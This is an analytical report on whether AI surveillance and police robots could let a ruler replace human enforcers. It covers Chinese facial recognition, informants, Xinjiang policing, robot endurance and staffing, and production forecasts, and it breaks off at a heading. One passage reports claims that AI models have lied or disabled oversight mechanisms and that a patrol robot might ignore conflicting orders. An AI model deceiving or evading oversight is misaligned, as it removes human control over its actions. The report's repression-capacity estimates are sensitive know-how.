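Patrol robots and police drones have worked at particular sites, but a ruler needs to know whether a whole country could manage with fewer police. Researchers have studied this with data from hundreds of Chinese cities and from two centuries of guerrilla war. In China, facial recognition seems to have prevented some unrest while barely reducing police recruitment, and the state still relies on millions of informants. In the guerrilla wars, armies with more vehicles did worse against insurgents. Most of these data predate the AI systems of the past few years, so they are a less reliable guide to what surveillance technology could soon do.

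### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Chinese police bought facial recognition on a large scale in the 2010s, and Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether it reduced unrest in *AI-tocracy* (2023). They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports. They then searched almost 3 million government contracts and found 28,023 purchases from facial-recognition companies by police and other public security agencies. Their data cover 344 prefectures, each usually a city and the counties around it.

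Police bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation higher (a standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from the average), purchases in the next quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher. Because prefectures with more unrest buy more of the technology, a simple comparison between prefectures is misleading and could make it look useless even if it worked.

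The researchers used the weather to get around this problem. When people protest somewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder, rain and air pressure help predict where else unrest will break out that day. Police cannot control the weather, so it provides something close to a natural experiment. The researchers asked whether the same weather led to less unrest in prefectures that had already bought more facial recognition. With everything measured in standard deviations from the average, their main estimate is roughly:

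unrest due to weather = weather × (0.92 − 0.23 × stock of facial recognition)

The weather's effect is 0.92 in a prefecture with an average stock and 0.69, a quarter less, in one with a stock one standard deviation above average.

| One standard deviation more of | Effect of the weather on unrest |
|---|---|
| Police facial recognition | a quarter smaller |
| Police facial recognition and cameras combined | more than half smaller |
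| Police cameras alone | no detectable change |
| AI that agencies outside public security bought | no detectable change |

Cameras became useful only when police also had software to identify people in the footage, so a ruler who bought millions of cameras without that software might gain little.

The main estimate is imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from almost no effect to a reduction of about half. Police also chose where to buy facial recognition, so the prefectures with large stocks may have differed in other ways. However, AI in their hospitals and schools was not associated with less unrest, as would be expected if these prefectures were just better run or keener on new technology. This makes the result more credible but does not rule out every other explanation.

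Beraja and his co-authors say they do not think AI is the main reason for China's stability, at least so far. Their result also does not show how much human work the technology saved. Software can pick out a new face at a protest, but someone still has to visit and warn that person, and the warning may be what keeps them at home next time.

### Police recruitment after the purchases

*AI-tocracy* also has the most direct evidence on police numbers. One year after police departments bought facial recognition, they hired fewer people, and desk jobs made up a larger share of the new posts. Beraja and colleagues suggest that the technology can replace some patrol officers but that departments need office staff to analyse its output.

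The drop in hiring was small. An increase of one standard deviation in contracts was associated with a decrease of about 0.07 standard deviations in hires, or roughly six people a year in a prefecture that hired 59 on average. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level, so it could easily be due to chance. It also does not use variation in the weather, so departments that bought AI may have cut recruitment for unrelated reasons.

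The hiring data are probably incomplete as well. They imply about 20,000 recruits a year across the 344 prefectures. A force of 2 million whose members serve for 30 years would need more than 60,000 a year just to replace those who retire.

Even if the effect is as large as reported, it would shrink a police force slowly. Suppose the invented country of 80 million has 240,000 police officers who each serve for 30 years, so it hires 8,000 a year. If facial recognition cut hiring by a tenth, the force would hire 800 fewer officers each year and be about 3% smaller after ten years.

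### China's informants

Minxin Pei, a political scientist, argues in his book *The Sentinel State* (2024) that Chinese surveillance depends mainly on people. The central records are secret, so he based his account on yearbooks and gazetteers, which most of China's nearly 3,000 county-level governments publish. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), he calls labour and organisation the "backbone" of the system.

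Pei estimates that general informants make up 0.7 to 1.1% of China's population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people. Most are unpaid. The total excludes specialised informants recruited by the police. The share is close to the Stasi's 1.1% in East Germany. At the same rate, the country of 80 million would have 560,000 to 880,000 informants, more than twice the 240,000 enforcers in the low case.

These informants help explain why China has so few police for its population. Pei estimates that there are about 2 million uniformed police, fewer than the 2.9 million that the Small Arms Survey lists. The party assigns much of the surveillance to universities, neighbourhood committees and state-owned companies. A country without such organisations might need more police per person than China, even if it bought the same cameras.

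Local officials and informants do most of the checking on people the state considers a risk, such as repeat petitioners, members of banned religious groups and former soldiers. Around politically sensitive dates, local authorities may assign five people to watch one important target. They could not do this for everyone. Pei estimates that two blacklists together contain 7.3 to 12.7 million names, and watching everyone on them this way would take about 37 to 64 million people. He thinks another 1% of the population could overwhelm the system by protesting or causing other trouble.

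Pei accepts that technology has greatly increased the party's ability to watch people, but he notes that targets can wear masks or leave their phones at home. He also admits that outsiders know little about how the high-tech surveillance works, because officials publish what they buy but keep the technical details secret. His evidence on labour is therefore much better than his evidence on technology, and he may underestimate how much work the machines already do.

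*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) found that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI after domestic unrest. Pei thinks these buyers will see more but will not match China's control, because they "cannot import the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party).

### Police recruitment in Xinjiang

In Xinjiang, the north-western region where most of China's Uyghurs live, the state added pervasive surveillance and huge numbers of police at the same time. China declared a "war on terror" in 2014 after attacks by Uyghur militants. *Securitizing Xinjiang* (Zenz and Leibold, 2019) describes the build-up that followed as unprecedented.

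Xinjiang advertised 90,866 security jobs between August 2016 and July 2017, nearly twelve times as many as in 2009, according to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. That was almost 4 jobs per 1,000 inhabitants in a region of about 24 million people, more than the median country's entire police force relative to population. About 95% of the jobs were for assistant police to staff an estimated 7,500 small "convenience police stations". Each station was meant to have 6 to 30 staff, or 45,000 to 225,000 in total.

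Zenz (2018), in *China's Repression and Internment of Uyghurs*, estimated that Xinjiang once had perhaps 60 to 80% of the national average of police per person. By 2017 the region had 478 police per 100,000 people, compared with 212 nationally, according to the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Policing East Turkistan*.

The state could build up this force quickly because assistant police need few qualifications. Jamestown Foundation's *Xinjiang's Rapidly Evolving Security State* explains that they work on contracts under a smaller number of better-trained officers and in theory have no enforcement powers. In one year, a single region advertised more security jobs than the roughly 64,000 humanoids that the world's factories could make at their late 2026 rate. Some of those jobs may not have been filled, but a ruler in a hurry can probably still find people faster than robots.

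Xinjiang does not prove that surveillance technology requires more police, because the state had other reasons to hire them. It was interning large numbers of Uyghurs in camps, which need guards however many cameras there are. The jobs also had a political purpose. They paid well for people with little education, many of them from ethnic minorities, and drew Uyghurs into policing their own communities. In their abstract, reproduced by the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation, Zenz and Leibold regard this employment as itself a way of keeping the region stable. A government that wanted only the police work done might have hired fewer people. But if technology could already have replaced police on a large scale, Xinjiang would have been an obvious place to see it, and the state hired tens of thousands instead.

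*AI-tocracy* may understate Xinjiang's role. Its main analysis leaves out provincial governments' contracts, and Xinjiang's provincial government signed almost 40% of the region's public security AI contracts.

### The time China took to build its camera network

China has spent about 25 years building its surveillance system. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (*Journal of Democracy*), dates the start to around 2000, when ministries and police forces began to digitise their work and the state put up more cameras. China now has 700 million cameras, or one for every two people. It has added an average of 28 million a year, about 0.4% of the roughly 7 billion cameras that factories now make annually.

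Police probably own only a small part of this network. In the data behind *AI-tocracy*, public security agencies bought an average of 2,118 high-resolution cameras per prefecture each quarter, or about 3 million a year nationwide. Unless those records miss most purchases, other agencies, companies and households must have installed most of the 700 million cameras. The police may not be able to use all of them.

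Connecting the systems has been harder than buying the cameras. Weber says China has concentrated on combining its data for the past 15 years. Cities and provinces bought from different companies, and police software often does not work with other departments' systems, even within one city. The first projects to share data between provinces cover the regions around Beijing and Shanghai, which have about 283 million people, or a fifth of China's population. Information from Tibet still passes through several layers of officials before it reaches the capital.

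A country that started today would need less than 25 years, because much of the technology China had to wait for now exists. A smaller country could also save time by choosing one supplier and requiring every city to use compatible systems. China's experience still suggests that connecting cameras and databases would take several years, even if the equipment arrived in the first year.

### Mechanised armies and local knowledge

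Armies began replacing soldiers with machines long before facial recognition, and their record against insurgents is poor. *Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson, 2009) covers 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths and rebels who fought as guerrillas. Major powers won 81% of these wars before the First World War but only 40% afterwards, and other states' success rate fell from 80% to 33%. The paper counts only political victories, so a government that won every battle but then gave in to the rebels' demands does not count as a winner.

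Lyall and Wilson blame much of this decline on mechanisation, which they measured as the number of soldiers per armoured vehicle in the government's army a year before the war. The least mechanised quarter of armies had more than 834 soldiers per vehicle, while the most mechanised quarter had 11 to 108. Among 167 wars since 1918, moving from the least mechanised quarter to the most mechanised halved the government's estimated probability of victory. This estimate accounts for foreign support for the rebels, foreign occupation and other factors, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a 7% to an 89% reduction.

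They attribute the result to what they call information starvation. Nineteenth-century armies took food and fodder from the local population, often by force, and in doing so learned who held power and who hated whom. A mechanised army brings its fuel and spare parts from home and lives on large bases. It also has fewer soldiers free to walk around, since a tank alone needs a crew of four. Without local knowledge, the army punishes the wrong people and drives others to join the rebels.

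To examine this explanation more closely, Lyall and Wilson compared two American divisions in neighbouring parts of northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004.

| | 101st Air Assault Division | 4th Infantry Division |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 20,000 | 17,000 |
| Soldiers per vehicle | 68 | 10 |
| Residents of its area | 6.4 million | 3.4 million |
| Patrols per day | 200–250, mostly on foot | 169, mostly in vehicles |
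| Arrests per day | 11 | 33 |
| Soldiers killed | 84 | 34 |

The patrol figure for the 4th Division covers a larger task force of 35,000 soldiers, so the real gap was even wider. Residents gave the 101st no tips in May 2003 and about 370 a week by January 2004. The 101st suffered about five attacks a day, while the 4th Division had the highest known rate of any American division in Iraq. An army investigation found that the 4th was "grabbing whole villages" because its soldiers could not tell who mattered.

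The 101st did better with about 3 soldiers per 1,000 residents than the 4th Division did with 5, so what soldiers did mattered more here than how many there were per resident. The two areas were similar, but the 4th's included Saddam Hussein's birthplace, where many Iraqi generals lived. The 101st's was larger and more rugged, with about 110,000 demobilised soldiers and a bitter rivalry among the Kurds. The study calls the comparison "suggestive, not definitive".

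The same caution applies to the wider study, because armies with many tanks may have prepared for other kinds of war, trained their soldiers differently or faced enemies that were harder to beat. Unlike a tank, which takes four soldiers away from foot patrols, a robot with no operator would take none, though support staff would still have to maintain it. An army using robots would still learn less from residents if they were less willing to confide in a machine than in a soldier they saw every day.

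### AI as a substitute for local knowledge

A modern ruler might not need residents to talk, because phones, cameras and payment records can reveal where people go and whom they meet, and AI can search all of it. Lyall and Wilson wrote in 2009 that no technology could replace what soldiers learned from the people around them, but computers could do far less with video and text then. According to Weber, Chinese police can now use AI models to search hundreds of thousands of cameras for a person in a green hoodie or a car that has behaved unusually over the past week. East Germany's secret police collected more than its analysts could read, but Weber argues that AI has made such analysis trivially easy.

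*AI-tocracy* gives this argument some support. It found that facial recognition reduced unrest, which should not have happened if machines always left the state ignorant. It also found that cameras helped only when combined with recognition software, which suggests that analysis was the missing part.

But identifying people is easier than understanding them. A camera can show that two men met in a teahouse, while a neighbour might know that they are planning a strike or that one owes the other money. Police could sometimes learn this by using AI to read private messages, unless people stop writing such things down. Informants, though, can lie, settle scores or protect their friends. Weber thinks China's leaders value AI partly because it gives them information that local officials have had no chance to distort.

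China's recent failures to prevent mass gatherings suggest that information is not enough. In November 2022, thousands of people in several cities protested against covid restrictions, even though China had the world's largest AI-based public surveillance system. In 2024, tens of thousands of students in Henan province took up cycling 65 km at night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng. The authorities watched the rides for weeks but were surprised by how popular they became, and shut them down only after cyclists had clogged the highway. Officials had plenty of information about the cyclists but misjudged what it meant, and it is unclear whether better AI would have helped.

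### Chinese plans for policing with few people

Weber argues that the party wants a surveillance state that needs few people, with AI working through drones, driverless vehicles and humanoid robots. Parts of this already exist in the Binjiang district of Hangzhou, where police introduced a humanoid called Bin Xiaoxin in March 2025. It works with drones, other robots and driverless cars. The plan is to have enough machines to patrol around the clock even while some are charging or under repair.

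The same month, the Chinese technology company Lenovo introduced a city management system that can carry out decisions as well as recommend them. Yichang and Wuyishan were the first cities to adopt it. People still set its goals and approve its most important decisions. Weber relies mainly on Chinese news reports of the launch, which do not show how well the system works or whether either city has reduced its staff.

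Software can already enforce some orders without a robot or an officer. The state can disable a person's train ticket or prevent a connected car from starting. Weber suggests that AI agents could soon cancel a dissident's travel bookings, or block transport payments while still letting the person buy food. Such controls could replace some of the people who now watch a target's front door, without new machines. But they only work on people who depend on connected services, and they can't stop someone from walking to a protest.

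Weber goes much further in two hypothetical scenarios about the future. In one, AI identifies everyone at a protest, restricts their movements and assigns them community service and daily indoctrination sessions, while human officials step in only if something unusual happens. In the other, a self-driving car locks a dissident inside and drives to a police station. He also predicts that robots will arrest dissidents directly, but he gives no date and describes no case of a robot doing so.

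In October 2025, Chinese police robots could identify suspicious behaviour and direct people, but the rules did not allow them to make arrests, and they did not carry out in-person checks on blacklisted people. Chinese police follow the maxim "digital assistants, not digital deciders", and officers say that people are still better at calming a crowd or managing a crisis. The government could change the rules immediately, but it would still need machines that could handle a person who resists.

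China's leaders may also hesitate to give up human control. Weber notes that some AI models have already lied or disabled oversight mechanisms, and that a patrol robot might learn to ignore an order that conflicts with its goal. If the party replaced its police, it would depend on systems that nobody fully understands, but keeping people in charge would still expose it to their mistakes, such as letting the student cyclists continue for weeks and then banning them in a panic.

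## Engineering data: running time, repair, charging and electricity

A force of machines that patrols around the clock, as police in Binjiang plan, needs spares. The number depends on how long each machine runs, how long it takes to charge and how often it breaks down. Makers usually publish running and charging times but rarely failure rates, so every estimate of the replacement ratio is partly a guess.

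### Running time and charging

The table compares the humanoid Atlas, the quadruped Spot and the patrol drone Matrice 4D. Boston Dynamics (2026) sells Atlas for factory and warehouse work, and the company's *Spot Specifications* gives the figures for Spot. The Chinese maker DJI sells the Matrice 4D with a dock that shelters and charges it. All the figures are makers' claims except those in the last row. There, McKinsey's consultancy report *Humanoid robots* gives a range for most humanoids, and *Harness Robotic OS* (2026) describes an outdoor trial of patrol software on a quadruped.

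| | Humanoid (Atlas) | Quadruped (Spot) | Patrol drone (Matrice 4D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | 4 hours | 90 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Running time in harder use | 2 hours, lifting heavy loads | 60 minutes, powering extra equipment | 47 minutes, hovering |
| Charging time | 1.5 hours | 50 minutes to 80%, 2 hours to full | 27 minutes, from 15% to 95% |
| Battery swap | 3 minutes, by the robot itself | – | – |
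| Battery life | not given | not given | 400 charges |
| Service life and failure rate | not given | not given | not given |
| Running time from other sources | 2–4 hours | over 3 hours | – |

Charging limits how much of the time each machine can work. The drone uses 80% of its battery in about 43 minutes of flight and then charges for 27, so it can fly at most 62% of the time. Spot with extra equipment runs for 48 minutes on an 80% charge and needs 50 minutes to regain it, so it can run at most 49% of the time. Atlas could work 73% of the time if it waited for its battery to charge, and nearly 99% if it swapped batteries, not counting the walk to the charging station.

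When the air around Spot's dock reaches 35°C, an 80% charge takes two and a half hours, and the maximum share of time Spot can operate falls from 49% to 24%. A hot country would therefore need twice as many Spots in summer. Other quadrupeds run longer. The robot in the *Harness* trial lasted more than three hours, and Unitree advertises up to five hours for its B2, according to *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025).

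Travel to and from the target also uses up running time. DJI says the Matrice 4D can fly 10 km from its dock, hover for 18 minutes and return safely. Flying there and back takes about 22 minutes and charging takes 27, so the drone spends only about a quarter of its time over the target. Watching one place continuously from 10 km away would take four drones, compared with two if the dock were beside it.

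### Robots needed to cover one post

Covering a post around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks. Leave, illness and training raise that to about five. A robot with 50% availability works 84 hours a week, so two robots can cover the post if one always works while the other charges. If they do the job as well as people, the replacement ratio is about 0.5 robots per person, or about 0.4 counting leave, illness and training.

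The same calculation works for other machines. Since a person is on duty for about a fifth of all hours:

replacement ratio = 0.2 ÷ (availability × performance)

Performance here means how much of a person's work the machine does in an hour on duty. The ratio rises above one when availability multiplied by performance falls below 0.2. The values below are assumptions.

| Situation | Availability | Performance | Replacement ratio |
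|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps its own batteries, quick repairs | 90% | 100% | 0.2 |
| Charges half the time | 50% | 100% | 0.4 |
| Charges half the time, works half as well as a person | 50% | 50% | 0.8 |
| Waits weeks for spare parts, works half as well | 30% | 50% | 1.3 |
| Waits weeks for spare parts, works a quarter as well | 30% | 25% | 2.7 |

The third row is close to UBTECH's own estimate for its Walker S2. Success rates vary widely between tasks. New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Real-Work Evidence Tracker* reports that two Xiaomi humanoids fitting nuts on a car assembly line succeeded 90.2% of the time over three hours in March 2026. IIoT World reports that AgiBot claims more than 99.9% for a robot that loads tablets into a testing machine. Both tasks repeat one movement on identical parts, so neither figure helps much in predicting how well a robot would search a car.

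Patrol software is fairly good at spotting stationary things. In the *Harness* trial, the quadruped reached every point on its route and detected 95% of overflowing bins and blocked fire exits, but only 85% of damaged public facilities. Fewer than 5% of its detections were false. But if each of a million robots raised ten alarms a day and 4% were false, people would have to deal with 400,000 false alarms a day.

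A machine can also perform well on average and still be unable to do some tasks at all. Spot's top speed is 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk, so a suspect could escape by jogging. Atlas can lift 50 kg for a moment and 30 kg for longer, so it would take two or three of them to carry away a protester who goes limp, though police often send several officers for this too. Atlas also pauses when a person comes within a certain distance. This is sensible in a factory, but it would let anyone stop a police robot by walking up to it. Boston Dynamics could remove the rule for a police version, which would then need testing among people who physically resist.

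### Stairs, weather and sabotage

Stairs and rough ground are less of an obstacle than they were a few years ago. *Building Forest Inventories* describes five field campaigns in which quadrupeds coped with mud, branches and undergrowth, and covered up to a hectare in 20 minutes. But Boston Dynamics' *About Spot* specifies stairs that meet the US building code, with steps about 18 cm high and at least 25 cm deep. Many old apartment blocks have steeper stairs. Spot also needs more than 2 lux of light, roughly ten times the light of a full moon, so it might need its own lamp during a power cut.

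Drones depend more on the weather than ground robots do. DJI's drone can fly in winds of up to 12 metres per second. Skydio sets the same wind limit for its dock and advises against flying its drone in more than about 6 mm of rain an hour, according to the *Datasheet Dock for X10D*. A storm beyond these limits would ground every drone in the city at once, so spares would not help. A ruler would need ground robots or people until the storm passed, although heavy rain also keeps many protesters at home.

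Sabotage has a similar effect if people organise it. A vandal who breaks one robot a month barely changes the average, but a crowd can attack every robot in a square in one evening. The ruler then needs a reserve, which does no daily work. If he kept a quarter of the fleet in reserve, he would need a third more machines to do the same daily work.

### Breakdowns, repairs and service life

Most public evidence on how often humanoids break down comes from their makers and leaves out important numbers. Figure AI ran its Figure 02 robots at a BMW factory in ten-hour shifts, five days a week, and reported more than 1,250 hours of operation. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports "minimal hardware failures" and identifies the forearm as the part that failed most, but gives no failure count. The company set a goal of no human interventions per shift, but Assembly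 Magazine noted that Figure shared no data on whether the robots met its performance goals.

Even if nothing had failed, those 1,250 hours would show with 95% confidence only that the robots average more than about 420 hours between failures, or two and a half weeks of round-the-clock duty. Makers of fixed factory arms claim 40,000 to 100,000 hours between failures, according to *The fake news about robots and their reliability* (Sickler, 2019). At 40,000 hours, an arm that never stopped would fail about once every four and a half years. Humanoids may eventually match that, but Atlas has more ways to fail, because it can fall over and has 56 joints, compared with six on a typical factory arm.

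Waiting for repairs can reduce a robot's availability more than the breakdowns themselves. Suppose a robot works 84 hours a week, or 50% of the time, and fails after every 500 hours of work, about once every six weeks. If a technician fixes it within a day, its availability drops only from 50% to 49%. If it waits four weeks for a part, its availability drops to 30%.

Boston Dynamics says that every limb of its Atlas robot can be replaced in under five minutes, and customers can train to do repairs on site, according to The Decoder's *Boston Dynamics unveils production Atlas designed for warehouses and factory floors*. Repairs this fast require spare limbs in stock. Those limbs use the same motors and reducers as new robots, so a country short of those parts would have to choose between repairing its fleet and enlarging it.

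Nobody has run humanoids or police quadrupeds in large numbers for long enough to measure their service life. If they lasted three to five years on the street, 20 to 33% would need replacing each year, or 20,000 to 33,000 machines in a fleet of 100,000. That lifespan is a guess, but the resulting loss rate is far below that of wartime FPV drones, which usually fly only once.

Owners may retire early models sooner because better ones replace them. Figure began retiring its entire Figure 02 fleet when Figure 03 came out, about a year and a half after Figure 02 first ran. A ruler could keep old robots for guard duty but would need to stock parts for several generations at once.

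If a drone flies constantly, its battery wears out long before the drone does. At 20 flights a day, a Matrice 4D would use up its battery's 400 charges in about three weeks and need more than 15 new batteries a year. Las Vegas police drones average about 130 flights a year each, and at that rate one battery would last three years. Round-the-clock patrols would need far more batteries and labour per drone than current American programmes do.

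### Electricity for a million machines

If each machine draws 500 watts on average, a million of them draw 0.5 gigawatts, or about 4.4 terawatt-hours a year. Germany, which has about 84 million people, uses roughly 500 terawatt-hours a year, so the machines would add less than 1% to its demand. In a poorer country with the same population that used a tenth as much electricity, they would add about 9%, which could seriously strain a grid that already has blackouts.

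The assumption of 500 watts is reasonable for quadrupeds. Spot's battery holds 564 watt-hours and lasts 90 minutes, so the robot uses about 376 watts. A quadruped from the South Korean company Rainbow Robotics uses about 450 watts. The Matrice 4D needs less than 200 watts in the air, although its air-conditioned dock can draw up to 800. Humanoids may need more. *ToddlerBot* (2025), a paper about a small research robot, notes that power supplies for full-size humanoids often exceed 2 kilowatts. That is their peak output, and a robot standing guard needs much less. Even if a million humanoids averaged 2 kilowatts day and night, they would use about 3.5% of Germany's electricity.

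The calculation also assumes that every machine draws power all year. Machines that work half the time would use about half as much, plus charging losses. Electricity is therefore unlikely to limit the size of the fleet in a middle-income or rich country, though a power cut could still stop it.

### Charging points, data links and computing

Providing charging points is a bigger job than generating the power. If machines spend half their time charging, a million of them need about 500,000 charging points. Most can use an ordinary electricity supply, since DJI's dock runs on 100 to 240 volts and Atlas's charger on 110 or 220. But each DJI dock holds one drone and weighs 55 kg, and workers have to find a site for it, connect it and protect it from thieves and protesters.

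Ground robots also need transport. Spot can walk less than 9 km on a charge, so covering a rural district would take vans as well as docks. Crowds can block those vans. *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (Guillaud, 2026) reports that on 4 July 2026, fireworks and traffic jams in San Francisco disrupted driverless taxis and drained many of their batteries, and the stranded cars made the jams worse.

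Data links may fail sooner than power or transport. In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, where the robotaxi company Waymo had about 1,000 cars. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Requests came in faster than staff could answer them, some cars held up traffic while they waited, and Waymo suspended the service. The blackout also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo has since begun changing its software so that cars can make more decisions without human help in a blackout.

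Other companies' vehicles depend on people too. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven driverless-vehicle companies the office questioned use remote staff, and all refused to say how often. Several said their vehicles often pull over and stop if they cannot reach those staff in time. Stopping is usually safe for a taxi, but a police robot that stopped whenever it lost its connection would be useless against anyone with a jammer. One that carried on alone could shoot people without anybody in command knowing.

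Sending all the video to a control room would overload most networks. The Matrice 4D records its best video at 40 megabits per second. A million machines sending that continuously would produce about 430 million gigabytes a day. At a protest, a mobile mast with a capacity of 1 gigabit per second could carry only 25 such streams, even if no phones were using it. Machines can avoid most of this traffic by analysing video on board and sending only alarms and short clips.

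On-board analysis reduces the need for data centres but does not remove it. *Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems* (Corpuz and Bogle, 2026) reports that Agility Robotics manages its warehouse humanoids with software that runs on Amazon's cloud. A ruler who bought such a system would depend on a foreign company that could switch it off. If he built his own and ten machines shared one advanced AI chip, a million machines would need 100,000 chips. The chips would add little to total electricity use, but a country under export controls might struggle to buy them.

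### Support staff

Robotaxi companies have the best public figures on how many people are needed to run a large fleet of autonomous machines. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 remote staff were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. They respond to requests from the cars but do not drive them remotely. At five people per round-the-clock post, Waymo would need about 350 such staff, or 0.12 per car.

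Depots need more people than remote assistance does. Later in 2026, Waymo had more than 3,800 cars in 14 cities and about 70 workers at each depot, according to Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*. The workers park and charge the cars, collect their data, fix technical problems and clean up after passengers. One depot per city would mean about 980 workers, or 0.26 per car. The true figure is probably higher, because the San Francisco area alone has several depots. Adding the remote staff brings the total to roughly 0.4 people per car, before counting engineers, managers and the suppliers' workers.

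Less mature systems need many more workers per vehicle. Cruise, which has since closed its robotaxi service, once had 1.5 workers for every car, and they stepped in every 2 to 5 km, according to Guillaud. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three robotaxis but have since relaxed the rule (Human Progress, *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*).

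A 2024 study by Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, gives a much lower estimate. It projects 114,000 jobs for 9 million autonomous vehicles deployed over 15 years, or about 13 workers for every 1,000 vehicles if all of them stay on the road. Fortune (2026) cites the study as finding that companies will need about 190 workers to build and service every 1,000 vehicles, but that figure counts only the vehicles added in a year. Waymo's current staffing per vehicle is about 30 times higher than the study's projection, which therefore assumes very large gains in efficiency.

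The number of people a ruler still needs is the replacement ratio multiplied by the support staff per machine.

| Support staff per machine | Ratio of 0.5 | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, as at Waymo | 0.2 people per enforcer replaced | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1.5, as at Cruise | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3 |

In the low case for the country of 80 million, replacing 240,000 enforcers at a ratio of 0.5 machines per enforcer would take 120,000 machines and, with Waymo's staffing, 48,000 support staff. At a ratio of 2 and with Cruise's staffing, it would take 720,000 support staff, three times the number of enforcers replaced, and the ruler would be better off keeping his police. Police robots may need less cleaning than taxis, but they would take more deliberate damage.

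### The power to stop the machines

Support staff can refuse to work, as police can, but a mechanics' strike takes effect more slowly than a police strike because the machines keep working until they break. If robots fail at random, on average once in 500 hours of work, about half the fleet would still be working after four weeks without repairs. If they averaged 5,000 hours between failures, 93% would be. A ruler could use those weeks to hire replacements or arrest the strikers. Power and telecoms workers could stop the fleet much faster, since most of these machines run for only a few hours on a charge. DJI's dock has a backup battery that lasts more than four hours, but that battery cannot charge the drone.

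Some support staff would be easy to replace. Waymo's depot workers work for a contractor and get about a week of training after orientation. Remote staff can live abroad, as half of Waymo's do, according to Senator Markey's office, so a ruler could hire foreigners who have no relatives in the crowd. Engineers who write the control software are harder to replace and could do more damage, because one bad update can disable every machine at once. The ruler might keep them working by threatening them, but would need other engineers to check their work.

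Robots may also take over much of the servicing. Atlas already changes its own battery, and another robot may be able to fit a limb that a technician can replace in five minutes. Waymo's cars now drive themselves to their chargers, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo’s investments in San Francisco may be paying off*. People will probably keep the harder jobs longest, such as diagnosing an unfamiliar fault, rebuilding a damaged joint or restoring a broken network.

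If robots did 90% of the support work, the 48,000 staff in the low case would shrink to 4,800. The ruler could pay that few people very well and watch them closely. But each of them would be responsible for 25 machines, and a walkout by a few hundred specialists could do as much harm as a mutiny by thousands of police.

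## Forecasts of how fast robot production could grow

Forecasts of how long a huge expansion in robots would take range from a few months to 20 years. Most count from when robots can do most human physical work, and leave out the years of development before that. The forecasts were made with factories and building sites in mind, but a ruler who wanted police robots would depend on the same assembly lines and parts suppliers.

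### Current growth rates

Epoch AI's forecast is the most detailed. Denain and Rivière measured how fast output of each type of robot grew between 2022 and 2025. They then estimated how much faster it could grow after a demand shock, a sudden and very large rise in orders.

| Type | Doubling time, 2022–2025 | Growth per year | Doubling time after a demand shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 6 months | 4-fold | – |
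| Quadrupeds | 10 months | 2.3-fold | 5–8 months |
| Drones | 33 months | 1.3-fold | 10–16 months |
| Wheeled robots | 42 months | 1.2-fold | 10–16 months |
| Robotic arms | 98 months | 1.1-fold | 10–16 months |

The humanoid trend is the least reliable of the five. It starts from a few hundred robots, and most buyers want them for research or publicity rather than for work. Denain and Rivière therefore assume that the doubling time will lengthen to about nine months by the end of 2027, when the world would be making about 200,000 humanoids a year.

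So far, that looks about right. Counterpoint's figures imply that output rose from a yearly rate of 44,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 to 64,000 in the third quarter, a doubling time of about eight months. If output doubles every nine months from now on, it will reach about 230,000 a year by the end of 2027.

### Past demand shocks

To see how a shock might affect production, Denain and Rivière compared how fast the output of several products grew before and after a war suddenly raised demand. The last column shows the later growth divided by the earlier growth.

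| Product | Growth per year before | Growth per year after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65-fold | 4.7 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7-fold | 1.7 |
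| World FPV drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 1.2 |

The forecasts multiply annual growth by an acceleration factor of 1.4 to 2.2, a range that excludes the highest and lowest cases, rubber and drones. Output of quadruped robots already grows 2.3-fold a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 gives 3.2-fold growth, or a doubling every seven months, and multiplying by 2.2 gives about 5-fold growth, or a doubling every five months. An industry already growing fast may have less room to speed up, but American tank output was growing 2.6-fold a year before it accelerated.

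Aircraft production shows how much a rich country can increase its output. American factories made 921 warplanes in 1939 and 96,318 in 1944, according to Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes*. Output doubled about every nine months for five years. The industry also made several thousand civilian planes in 1939, so its total output started well above 921.

To achieve this growth, American airframe makers expanded their workforce from 59,000 in 1940 to 939,000 in 1943. The main shortage was at first factories and machine tools, then materials, and finally labour. The government paid for most of the new plants and owned about 90% of the industry's capacity by the end of the war. Large British and French orders had started the expansion before the United States entered the war, which saved roughly a year.

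Synthetic rubber is a better comparison for a ruler whose country has no existing industry. It had the fastest growth in the table, but even with unlimited demand and government money, the United States needed four years to build the industry from almost nothing.

### Ukraine's growth and the world's

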